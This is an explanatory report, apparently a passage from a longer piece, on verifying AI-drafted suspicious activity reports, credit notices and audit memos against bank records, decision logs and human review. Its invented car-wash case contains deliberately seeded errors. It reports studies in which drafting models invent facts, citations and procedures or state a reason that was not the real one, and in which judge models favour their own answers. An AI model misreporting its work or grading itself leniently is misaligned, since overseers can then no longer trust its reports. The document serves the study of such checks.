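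Reading a model's internal activity is not yet a reliable way to find the real reason for its decision. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for translating that activity into text. Karvonen and colleagues tested this method and two other tools, and none helped predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. The translations usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior, but almost never stated that the detail caused the behavior.

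## How can a draft be checked against the record and the decision?

Software can catch many wrong amounts, dates and citations by comparing a draft with the case file. Overstated wording is harder to catch, and automated checks still miss most omissions. The evidence on file can't show whether a stated reason is the real reason for the decision, so a checker also needs a record from when the bank or lender made it.

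### A draft with known errors

In this invented case, a bank is reviewing a customer who owns a car wash. The file contains seven records:

| Record | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | March 3 | Cash deposit of $9,400 |
| T2 | March 5 | Cash deposit of $9,200 |
| T3 | March 9 | Cash deposit of $8,900 |
| T4 | March 12 | Cash deposit of $9,500 |
| T5 | March 13 | Wire of $30,000 to an equipment maker in Turkey |
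| K1 | January 10 | Customer profile: about $12,000 a month expected in cash deposits, no earlier transfers abroad |
| N1 | March 18 | Call note: the customer says the wire paid for washing equipment, and has sent an invoice for $30,000 |

On March 25, the committee that decides on filings wrote a separate note: "File. Ten days' cash was three times the expected monthly total." A drafting model then received the seven records, but not the note, and wrote five sentences, each with a citation.

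| | Draft sentence | Record cited | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The customer deposited $37,900 in cash between March 3 and March 12." | T1–T4 | The deposits add up to $37,000 |
| 2 | "The largest deposit, $9,500, came on March 9." | T3, T4 | It came on March 12 |
| 3 | "The customer structured the deposits to avoid a federal cash report." | T1–T4 | Nothing on file shows this purpose |
| 4 | "On March 13, the customer wired $30,000 to an equipment maker in Turkey." | T7 | There is no record T7 |
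| 5 | "The bank is filing because the customer had never sent money abroad before." | K1 | The committee gave a different reason |

The draft also leaves out the expected level of cash deposits and the customer's invoice.

In a claim-level check, the checker splits the draft into single statements and tests each one against the evidence. Sentence 2 contains two statements. It correctly gives the largest deposit as $9,500 but wrongly dates it March 9. Splitting the sentence keeps the checker from approving all of it because half is right, but the checker still has to find the error.

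### Citations

The easiest test is whether each cited record exists. Software can look up the record numbers and would catch sentence 4, which cites T7, a record that isn't in the file. The sentence is true and only needs to cite T5 instead, so a bad citation doesn't prove that a statement is false. The other four sentences pass this test despite their errors.

A genuine source can also contradict the statement that cites it. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a study of AI-written legal research reports in Chinese, describes a report that cited a real appeal judgment about a family property arrangement. The report said the court had treated the arrangement as a gift contract, but one of the parties had argued this and the court had rejected the argument. Similarly, a SAR draft could say that a customer admitted an accusation when the cited call note records that the customer denied it.

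This gap between valid and accurate citations seems to be common. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) cites research on AI agents that write long reports. Most links in those reports worked and led to relevant pages, but the statements citing them reflected those pages accurately much less often. Accuracy fell further as the agents made more searches and other tool calls.

A better test is to measure how far the cited records support the statement. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) scores full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0, taking all the cited passages together. Sentence 5 would score 0.5, because K1 confirms that the customer had not sent money abroad before but not that this was why the bank filed.

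### Amounts and dates

Software can add up T1 to T4 and find that the total in sentence 1 is $900 too high. The error in sentence 2 is harder to catch because $9,500 and March 9 both appear in the records it cites. The software has to check that the amount and the date belong to the same transaction.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that mix-ups of this kind were more common than invented numbers in research papers written by AI agents. They examined 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

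Their own checker uses fixed rules instead of a language model. It uses the words around a number to match it to a result, then compares that match with the matches for decoys of similar value. It certified 85 claims, and human annotators traced 78 of them (92%) to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the others were traceable too, so a bank using such a checker should send a claim it doesn't certify to a person instead of deleting it. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the correct claims but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

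Bank transactions should be easier to check than research results, because each row has one date and one amount. If the drafting model must cite one row for each individual amount, software can compare the fields directly. The software also needs a rule for rounding. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation*, a 2026 study of claims about large tables, the language model Llama 3.3 often rejected claims as false if they contained any rounding, until the researchers told it to allow small differences.

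For a credit notice, the checker also has to use the scoring model's attributions to check whether the draft correctly presents each factor as helping or hurting the applicant, since drafting models sometimes give a fact that helped as a reason for refusal.

### Wording

Sentence 3 passes the citation and amount checks because the four deposits exist and each was below $10,000, but its only unsupported word is "structured".

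People also turn uncertain statements into definite ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 reference notes clinicians had written about medical consultations and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. In one example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. This is another reason not to treat investigators' old narratives as the correct answers when testing a drafting model.

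A bank could use a word list to flag terms such as "structured" and "concealed", and require a record that shows intent wherever they appear. But a list can't cover every way to imply intent, so a person or a second language model (which researchers call a judge) has to compare the meaning of the sentence with the records.

A judge is much more accurate when it has the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested three judges and found that their balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 50%. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for a missing source.

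With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges found 98% as many errors as they did with all of it. Giving a judge only part of the file is therefore practical for checking an amount against one transaction, but it is riskier for sentence 3, because the judge can't tell from an excerpt that no record shows the purpose.

Irrelevant material can make a judge perform worse. Giving a judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length as the source increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Naik and colleagues have their validation agent consult earlier narratives, which might mislead it in the same way.

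The judge can also be a small entailment model, which only assesses whether one statement follows from another. Kumar and colleagues also tried one. When the text stayed close to its source, it found about as many errors as the large language model (93% against 92%), with a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries that paraphrased their source, it did little better than guessing. It might therefore handle sentences 1, 2 and 4 well and sentence 3 badly.

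### Setting a threshold for the judge

A bank can't interpret an error rate without knowing how strict the checker is. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automated checkers on the same AI-written scientific answers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, mostly because strict checkers rejected citations that did support the text.

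Goo and colleagues propose using human labels to set the threshold for flagging statements. Suppose a checker scores each statement by how well the record supports it. The bank collects n statements that people have labeled unsupported and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. It then flags every new statement that scores no higher than the k-th score on that list, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the share of unsupported statements the bank is willing to miss.

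With 99 labeled statements and α = 10%, k is 90. A new unsupported statement's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the sorted scores, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th score. The method therefore catches at least 90% of unsupported statements on average.

This holds only if the new errors are as easy to recognize as the labeled ones. A bank that sets its threshold using obvious inventions will miss more than 10% of subtler errors like the one in sentence 3. The method also doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor checker could meet the 90% target by flagging nearly everything.

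### Errors that the writer and the judge share

A judge model is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the drafting model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

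Models are particularly bad at checking their own work. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six open models answered questions about medical images and then judged whether answers were correct. After adjustment for each model's general leniency, its odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because it repeated the original error or made a compatible one in 79% of cases.

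Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. They reduced each answer to one visual detail that would show whether it was wrong, and had the model look for that detail without telling it which answer the detail supported. For a SAR, a bank could similarly ask "On what date did the customer deposit $9,500?" instead of "Is this narrative accurate?" The judge can answer from the transaction table, and software can compare its answer with the draft. The study tested small models on images, so banks would need to test the approach on text.

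A second model can also help find errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left 43% undetected. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than two different ones.

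Adding more judges may bring little benefit. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested models on false references and found 30 false references that two models both missed. It suggests checking such cases against an outside database. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of automated judge made many of the same errors. If a bank can look up the answer in its own transaction system, it should do that before asking another model.

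### Facts left out

Checking the draft's own sentences would not reveal that the invoice is missing. A full claim-level check has to run in both directions. One set of prompts in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) does this by testing each statement in the draft against the source, then each fact in the source against the draft.

For the car wash, the checker would list the deposits, the expected cash level, the wire, the customer's explanation and the invoice. Comparing this list with the draft would show that the expected cash level, the explanation and the invoice are missing from the draft. If the owner also had a personal account that nobody had retrieved, the check would not find it.

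Simply asking an AI judge whether anything is missing doesn't work well. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of a judge pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, counting ties as half. Neither rewording the instructions, asking eight times, nor having software optimize the prompt produced a usable detector. Similarly, models that gave credit denials a general rating rarely detected when an explanation left out what the applicant needed to change.

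Listing the facts first produced better results. In one version, a model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a second step checked the note for each fact. This version flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that followed the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. Even the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. Both methods failed when a note left out a fact in one place but mentioned it in another.

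Someone also has to decide which facts are material. When two language models graded the importance of facts without written criteria, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate comparison, two models that used a written guide reached 0.66. For SARs, a bank could base such a guide on FinCEN's list of what a narrative must cover, and add any innocent explanation the customer has offered.

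Past documents can also be used to find out what experts consider important. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on older summaries by clinicians to predict which sentences from a patient's notes belong in a summary. *OmitEHR* then flags important sentences that an AI-written summary doesn't cover. The full check took less than 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. A bank could train a similar tool on its old SARs, but if its investigators usually left out customers' explanations, the tool would treat them as unimportant.

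*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested a method that doesn't need examples from experts. It changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also changes the probability. After adjustment for this, the method's AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

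Drafts that leave out just one fact may be the hardest to check. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify text removed from a document, and the models did worse when less was missing.

### A test on money-laundering alerts

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, combined several checks in one system. It doesn't draft SARs. It recommends whether to dismiss an alert, keep monitoring the customer or escalate the case, and explains why. The system has four stages:

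1. Software gathers policy documents, customer details, transactions, the reason for the alert and similar past cases, and gives each record an identifier.
2. A language model makes a recommendation and cites records for its reasons. It must list supporting evidence separately from evidence that is missing or points the other way.
3. Software checks that the cited records exist and that amounts and dates agree with them. If it finds an error, it tells the model what is wrong and asks for a new version.
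4. The system changes a fact or removes a cited record, runs the case again and checks whether the recommendation and explanation change accordingly.

The main dataset, SynthAML10, contains more than 16 million synthetic transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of a real bank's data. Torres and colleagues also used a simulator that creates transactions with known laundering patterns. They compared the full system with a language model that saw only the alert and some transactions, and with a version that retrieved records but had no counterfactual checks.

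| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical inconsistency | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Invented policy | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Counterfactual faithfulness | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Retrieval brought most of the improvement in citations, partly because the model working alone had no retrieved records to cite. Counterfactual checks halved the remaining numerical errors, but the paper gives no margins of error and doesn't specify whether the error rates are per alert, per sentence or per claim. It also doesn't name the language models.

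Citation validity is the share of cited records that exist in the retrieved set. A score of 0.98 means that about 2 in 100 citations were invented. The score doesn't measure how many statements were true.

Evidence support is the share of sentences whose cited records contain the names and numbers in the sentence. Sentence 2 in the car wash draft would pass, because T3 contains March 9 and T4 contains $9,500. Sentence 3 would also pass, since the measure doesn't test whether the records show the customer's purpose. More than 12% of sentences could therefore be unsupported even when the score is 0.88.

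The test for counterfactual faithfulness removes an important cited record and reruns the case. The model passes if it stops citing the record and changes its explanation or recommendation in the expected direction. Even the full system failed in about a quarter of cases, although the first condition is easy to meet because the software rejects citations to records no longer in the set.

Torres and colleagues planned to measure how often the explanations introduced facts that weren't in any cited record. That would have tested faithfulness more directly, but they don't report a result. They also didn't have investigators review the explanations, and they acknowledge that gains on synthetic data may not carry over to a real bank.

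A repair stage like theirs can make a draft worse if the feedback is wrong. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, revising answers using feedback from a judge that was not given the original instructions cut the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%. Asking the model to revise its answer without the judge's feedback raised the share to 87%. Torres and colleagues avoid this problem for amounts and dates by basing the feedback on a comparison with the records.

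### Restricting what the model can write

A bank can also prevent some errors by limiting what the drafting model can write. The strictest option is a fixed template, such as "The customer made ___ cash deposits totaling $___ between ___ and ___." Software calculates the values and fills the gaps, which would have prevented the wrong total in sentence 1. But a template can be wrong for the case, as the KONTOGRAPH sentence about zero payments showed, and it leaves out the invoice unless someone has added a field for it.

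A looser option lets the model write freely, but only from verified fields. *Behavioral Intelligence Platforms* (2026) describes a system for reporting on user behavior that checks a set of statistics for consistency, then passes only those statistics to the language model. The system's prompt includes instructions to copy every number exactly and to write "associated with" instead of "causes". A bank could similarly require "deposits below $10,000" instead of "structured". The draft might still violate such an instruction, so the bank would have to check it as well.

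*Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (May 2026) proposes suppressing any SAR statement whose attribution falls below a threshold. For a statement about a transaction, the attribution value must be in the top 30%. Statements about links between banks and about patterns over time have their own thresholds.

In the paper's drafts, which GPT-4o wrote from synthetic data, only 57.7% of the values, such as amounts, names of institutions and dates, matched the data. The paper doesn't compare these drafts with unrestricted ones, so it provides no evidence that suppressing statements makes a narrative more faithful.

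The paper also reports that 30%, 50% and 100% of statements met the three thresholds. The way the thresholds work fixes these figures in advance, so they were the same in all ten runs and don't measure the quality of the drafts. They are also hard to reconcile with the rule that the software removes every statement below its threshold, which should leave only statements that pass.

Even if the rule worked as intended, it could make omissions worse. In the car wash case, the customer's invoice would probably not have been an input to the scoring model, so the invoice would have no attribution and the software would suppress any sentence about it.

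### Checking the stated reason

Sentence 5 could pass every check against the seven records except the strictest test of support. Only the committee's note shows that the bank filed because of the cash deposits. Checkers should therefore compare the draft's facts with the evidence on file and its stated reasons with a record of the decision.

The note is useful only because it predates the draft. It could be incomplete or insincere, but it shows what the committee was willing to write down before it saw a more polished explanation.

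A counterfactual test can check the stated reason for a decision when software makes it, but the test is less informative when a person does. Torres and colleagues can remove a record to see whether their language model changes its recommendation, but this wouldn't show whether the record mattered to a committee.

### What the decision log must hold

An auditor needs the exact inputs and software behind a decision to rerun the case, and these can be lost even when someone intends to keep them. In Song's study of AI reviewers, for example, the records show which model Song requested but not which version the provider ran. For 360 of the 900 reviews, there was no raw model output, only a transcription. In one run, 92% of the recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song couldn't confirm that these findings were unedited model output and had to leave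 the run out.

A bank or lender that wants a later auditor to be able to rerun a decision should store the following when it makes the decision:

- **Inputs:** every record and value that the person or model received, with its source and the time of retrieval. A link to a customer profile isn't enough, because the profile may change.
- **Rules:** the policies, cut-offs and automatic refusals in force that day.
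- **Scoring model:** the exact version, the code that prepared the data, and the resulting score.
- **Attributions:** the method, the reference applicants, any random seed and the full list of values, not just the factors named in the notice.
- **Language model:** the version the provider actually ran, the full prompt, the settings, the results of any searches and the unedited output.
- **Human reasons:** who decided, when, and why, in a note written before the draft.
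- **Draft and checks:** each version of the text, the result of every check, the version of any model used as a judge, and all later edits.

The log should also include failed checks, so that a reviewer can see if, for example, the drafting model needed four attempts to produce a narrative without invented citations. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) describes a research system that stores the grade for every claim and the identity of the judge. This would let an auditor see whether a later change in error rates came from the drafts or from a new judge.

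Before changing a fact in a counterfactual test, the auditor should rerun the case unchanged and confirm that it produces the recorded score or decision. If it doesn't, the log is incomplete or the system varies from run to run, and the auditor could mistake that variation for the effect of the changed fact. With a language model, the auditor may need many unchanged runs to measure how much the answers vary.

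A lender can store its own scoring model for years, but a company that provides a language model over the internet may withdraw it. An auditor could then read the original output but not test how the model would have decided if the applicant's debts had been lower. A lender that lets a language model make credit decisions should therefore use one it can store itself, or get the provider to guarantee access to the version it used for as long as the decision can be challenged.

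## Does human review catch the errors?

Human review removes many errors from AI drafts, but in experiments, professionals have accepted wrong statements and advice that they had the skill to reject. No one seems to have published how often reviewers catch errors in AI-drafted SARs, denial notices or audit memos. The best evidence comes from consulting, medicine and policing, and from audit work done without language models.

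### What a signature would have to mean

Regulators hold a person or firm responsible for each of these documents, and sellers of drafting software rely on the same people to catch its mistakes. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* says regulators expect compliance staff and leadership to decide whether to file a SAR. Audit firms told the PCAOB that whoever uses a tool remains responsible for the work.

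Making someone responsible for an error doesn't ensure that anyone finds it. In the car wash case, a signature would give little assurance that the draft was accurate and complete unless the signer had checked its amounts, dates, wording and stated reason against the bank's records, and searched the file for facts it omits.

Checking a report's claims and looking for omissions takes time. *ComplAI* (2026), a student prototype from Duke University, produces a compliance report in about 25 seconds and allows about four minutes for review. If the report contained 40 factual claims, spending six seconds on each would leave the reviewer no time to look for omissions.

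### The cost of a 1% doubt

The compliance software firm Hummingbird decided against AI-written SAR narratives after early experiments with ChatGPT. In *Our Explorations with AI Narrative Generation*, Reiss reports that when the firm's engineers gave the model fictional cases, it invented a visit to a bank branch and contact with law enforcement. Telling it not to make up facts had little effect, but giving it a narrative from a similar case to imitate almost eliminated the invented details.

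Hummingbird still shelved the idea because investigators wouldn't know which narratives were sound. One engineer argued that even at 99% accuracy, "that 1% of doubt will force investigators to check every detail". Reiss thought this checking would take longer than writing the narrative by hand.

If a narrative makes 40 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. About one such narrative in three would therefore contain at least one error.

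| Accuracy of each claim | Narratives with at least one error |
|---|---|
| 99% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 3.9% |
| 99.99% | 0.4% |

Real errors probably cluster in complicated cases. If so, for the same accuracy per claim, fewer narratives would contain errors, but those that did would contain more of them.

Whether checking takes longer than writing depends on how quickly a reviewer can find a mistake. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a simple model. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, κ the average minutes needed to find it, R the minutes needed to fix it, and c the minutes it costs later if nobody finds it. The best checking time is κ × ln(q(c − R)/κ), or zero if that is negative.

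Suppose q is 33%, R is 10 minutes and c is 600. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, the reviewer should spend about 18 minutes checking. If it takes ten, they should spend about 30, which is roughly how long Hummingbird's customers say they spend writing a narrative, so the draft saves almost no time. These inputs are illustrative, and the model assumes at most one important error per draft, but the example shows why making a draft easier to check can matter as much as making it more accurate.

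Lijo estimates that, with a five-minute search and the same costs, a reviewer could skip checking only if at most about 0.85% of drafts contained errors. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets this limit, a bank would have to check about 350 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

Reviewers also need an accurate estimate of the error rate. Lijo had an AI reviewer check 40 short briefs against company filings. When told that 3% of drafts contained an error (the true rate was 30%), it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't significantly help. The test doesn't show how people would behave, but it suggests a risk for banks that use one model to check another.

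Hummingbird first proposed that the investigator write the narrative and the AI check it, but later switched to AI drafting. In *Using AI to Generate SAR Narratives*, Zhang described a tool that drafts the narrative with citations to the case data, and a separate validator. Zhang aimed for a first draft about 80% complete, and rejected a design in which the investigator would simply "review and approve" the text.

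The firm's newer products come closer to that design. *The Future of Compliance is Smarter and Faster* (Jenkins) describes agents that write narratives and prepare SARs for people to approve, change or override. By June 2026, the firm was offering customers a way to move from recommendations to automated case completion, with human checkpoints where they wanted them (Jenkins and Chuang, *Compliance AI, Orchestrated*).

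All of this is a vendor's account of its own products. Citations and validation may well have made checking easier, but none of the four posts gives an error rate or a measured review time, so they don't show that Hummingbird has solved the problem Reiss described.

### Auditors and consultants

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem the tool didn't flag. A reviewer makes the first kind of error by leaving "structured" in the car wash narrative and the second by not noticing the missing invoice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

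An experiment with consultants, which Lijo reanalyzed, showed what can happen when a model gives a convincing wrong answer. The researchers deliberately chose a business problem that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

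The consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner but were wrong more often, and those who had also received the overview did worst. Lijo points out that over-trust is only one explanation, because people may also check less when an experiment gives them little to lose. The task was more like deciding whether activity is suspicious than checking an amount against a bank statement. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants using it were faster and did better work.

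The closest experiments with auditors involved reviewing other people's work rather than AI-written memos. In one, auditors used a data analysis that contained a warning sign of fraud. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, 54% of those who had developed the analysis themselves called for more work, compared with 26% of those who had inherited it. An auditor who receives a finished memo from a drafting model is in much the same position as those who inherited the analysis.

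Carrasco (2016) planted errors in audit workpapers and had junior auditors review them. Those who had first prepared basic audit tasks found more of the mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. Juniors also performed better when a high-ranking auditor was physically present. If drafting models take over the preparation, firms may lose some of the experience that makes people good reviewers.

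Auditors can also trust AI too little. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) describes an experiment in which experienced auditors discounted high-quality specialist advice when AI supported it, and became more willing to accept management's aggressive estimates. An auditor might also dismiss a correct warning from an automated checker. This makes it hard to predict how the same auditor would treat an AI-written memo, particularly one that agrees with a conclusion they already favor.

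Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, proposed a more direct test. Auditors would either work on an allowance for loan losses themselves or have generative AI do it, and the researchers would then measure the auditors' judgment on a later task. The test would show whether delegating work makes auditors less careful afterwards, but not how many false statements they miss in a memo.

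Giving reviewers an AI assistant doesn't necessarily help them find mistakes. Brodeur and coauthors had teams of researchers try to reproduce published results, with or without AI. Teams with AI reproduced about as many results as teams without it, but AI assistance was associated with finding fewer major errors.

### Clinicians

Medicine has better evidence, including one experiment that followed the same cases from AI draft to edited note. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases after an hour's break. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

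One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in. This is encouraging, but it was one error in a short note, and the physicians had already written up the same patient by hand. A supervisor who signs a SAR or an audit memo may be seeing the details for the first time.

The researchers also found omissions in six drafts. They don't report how often the physicians restored the missing facts, so the study can't show whether people catch omissions as often as they catch inventions.

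Invented procedures also occur in commercial products. Fox and colleagues cite their own audit of three AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Two of them recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who signs such a note knows that they didn't examine the patient. Similarly, an auditor who did the work would know that nobody inspected invoices 9 to 12, but a partner who only reads the memo wouldn't.

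Wrong advice can make even experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

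Those falls would probably be smaller for a SAR's dates and amounts, which a reviewer can look up. Reading a mammogram takes judgment, so the study is more relevant to deciding whether wording implies guilt or whether an explanation for a wire transfer is credible. The study also tested a simulated system with frequent errors, not a drafting model in daily use.

Studies of drafted messages mostly measure how much correction the drafts need. Mass General Brigham reported that 58% of GPT-4's replies to patients needed no editing, while 7% would have been unsafe if sent unchanged. A doctor used to approving good drafts could easily miss an unsafe one. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of about 146,000 exchanges, which found that AI drafts often created more editing work than they saved.

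Outside experiments, doctors vary in how often they correct AI-written notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 UK general practitioners who used AI scribes, 41% reported correcting nearly all their notes and 16% reported correcting a tenth or fewer. These answers can't show which group missed more errors, because the doctors may have used different tools and couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed.

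### Police reports written from body-camera audio

A named official signs a police report and others rely on it later, as with a SAR or an audit memo. Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, writes a first draft of the report from an officer's body-camera recording. Police Magazine's *Axon's Report Generator* (2024) notes that the officer remains responsible for the complete report.

*No Man's Hand* (2024), a preregistered randomized trial, found that the drafting software Draft One did not make officers faster at writing reports. Police departments, however, have reported large time savings. According to KQED, the department in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it. The trial is stronger evidence because it assigned the tool at random, whereas officers in an ordinary comparison may choose to use it for their simpler cases.

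Review time may explain part of the difference. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. EFF, a digital rights group, reports that the deputy chief blamed the time officers spent reviewing the drafts. The ACLU cites a study of another tool, which found that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

Less is known about accuracy, because the randomized trial measured only speed. Axon ran its own comparison of narrative quality, in which 24 outside experts rated reports without knowing whether Draft One had written them. But finding an invented or missing fact requires comparing each report with the recording.

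The best-known error was easy to spot. In Heber City, Utah, an AI-written report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. A remark wrongly attributed to a suspect would be much harder to notice.

The software can also leave out anything nobody said aloud. The US Justice Department's COPS Office says these tools work from audio and can't interpret the video, so agencies encourage officers to describe what they see. A drafting model that never receives the committee's reasons for filing a SAR has the same limitation. Unlike many reviewers in banks and audit firms, though, the officer was at the scene and can correct the draft from memory.

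Utah and California passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Both require the report to disclose the use of AI and the officer to certify that they have reviewed the report. California also requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. A defense lawyer or auditor can then see what the officer changed, which they couldn't learn from the certification alone.

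### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The best-supported approach is to have people record their own reasons before they see the draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they must decide before seeing it. A written note of the decision also lets the reviewer check the draft's stated reason, and it takes little time to write if it is only a sentence or two long.

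Prompting people to think harder is less dependable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. People missed errors least often with a prompt called "Assumptions" and most often with one called "WhatIf", but neither differed significantly from having no prompt.

Showing the source beside each claim should help reviewers check amounts, dates and quotations. *Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. A link to the exact transaction makes checking easier than a link to a 60-page bank statement. Neither link would lead the reviewer to a fact the draft leaves out, so the reviewer also needs a list of important facts made without looking at the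 draft.

Planting known errors in a draft measures how well reviewers catch them. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested review of AI-written research this way. It gave machine-learning experts the same paper with 36 inserted errors and compared reviewers who had an AI audit tool with reviewers who had only the code and ordinary search. A bank could run the same test on copies of closed cases, which would avoid any risk of filing a false report.

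Suppose a bank plants 60 errors in drafts and reviewers catch 45 of them, or 75%. If reviewers have also corrected 30 real errors in similar drafts, the bank could estimate that those drafts contained about 40 and that reviewers missed ten. That estimate would be too low if the planted errors were easier to find than real ones, so the test should include overstated suspicion and missing explanations as well as wrong amounts. It should also include some clean drafts to show how often reviewers "correct" true statements.

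Sampling measures how many errors remain after a reviewer has signed off. A second person checks a random sample of finished reports fully against the file, preferably without seeing the first reviewer's notes. If 300 sampled reports are clean, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its reports contain an error that such a check would find. In a two-month pilot in outpatient clinics, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated errors in 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes by how much harm they could do. Banks could sensibly score errors in SARs the same way. Sampling won't fix the reports outside the sample, but it can reveal that reviewers have become careless.

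Keeping drafts and edits makes the other measurements easier. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found frequent changes to names, drug doses and test details, which suggests where reviewers and developers should look for errors. Many other edits only rearranged the text, so a heavily edited draft wasn't necessarily bad. A draft signed without changes may have been correct, or the reviewer may not have read it.

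### Human-written narratives contain errors too

An AI draft with mistakes may still be better than what a tired investigator would have written, since FinCEN was complaining about human-written narratives long before banks had AI to draft them. A fair test compares reports that people write alone with AI drafts that people have reviewed.

Song and colleagues made that comparison for discharge notes. Three senior physicians, who didn't know how each note had been produced, rated correctness from 1 to 5. The handwritten notes averaged 4.20, the edited AI drafts 4.38 and the unedited AI drafts 4.45. Editing slightly lowered the average rating, even though it usually removed the invented splint.

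The advantage in correctness is uncertain. The raters agreed only weakly on that measure, and when the researchers counted only the first rating of each case, the difference between edited drafts and handwritten notes was no longer significant (4.75 against 4.69).

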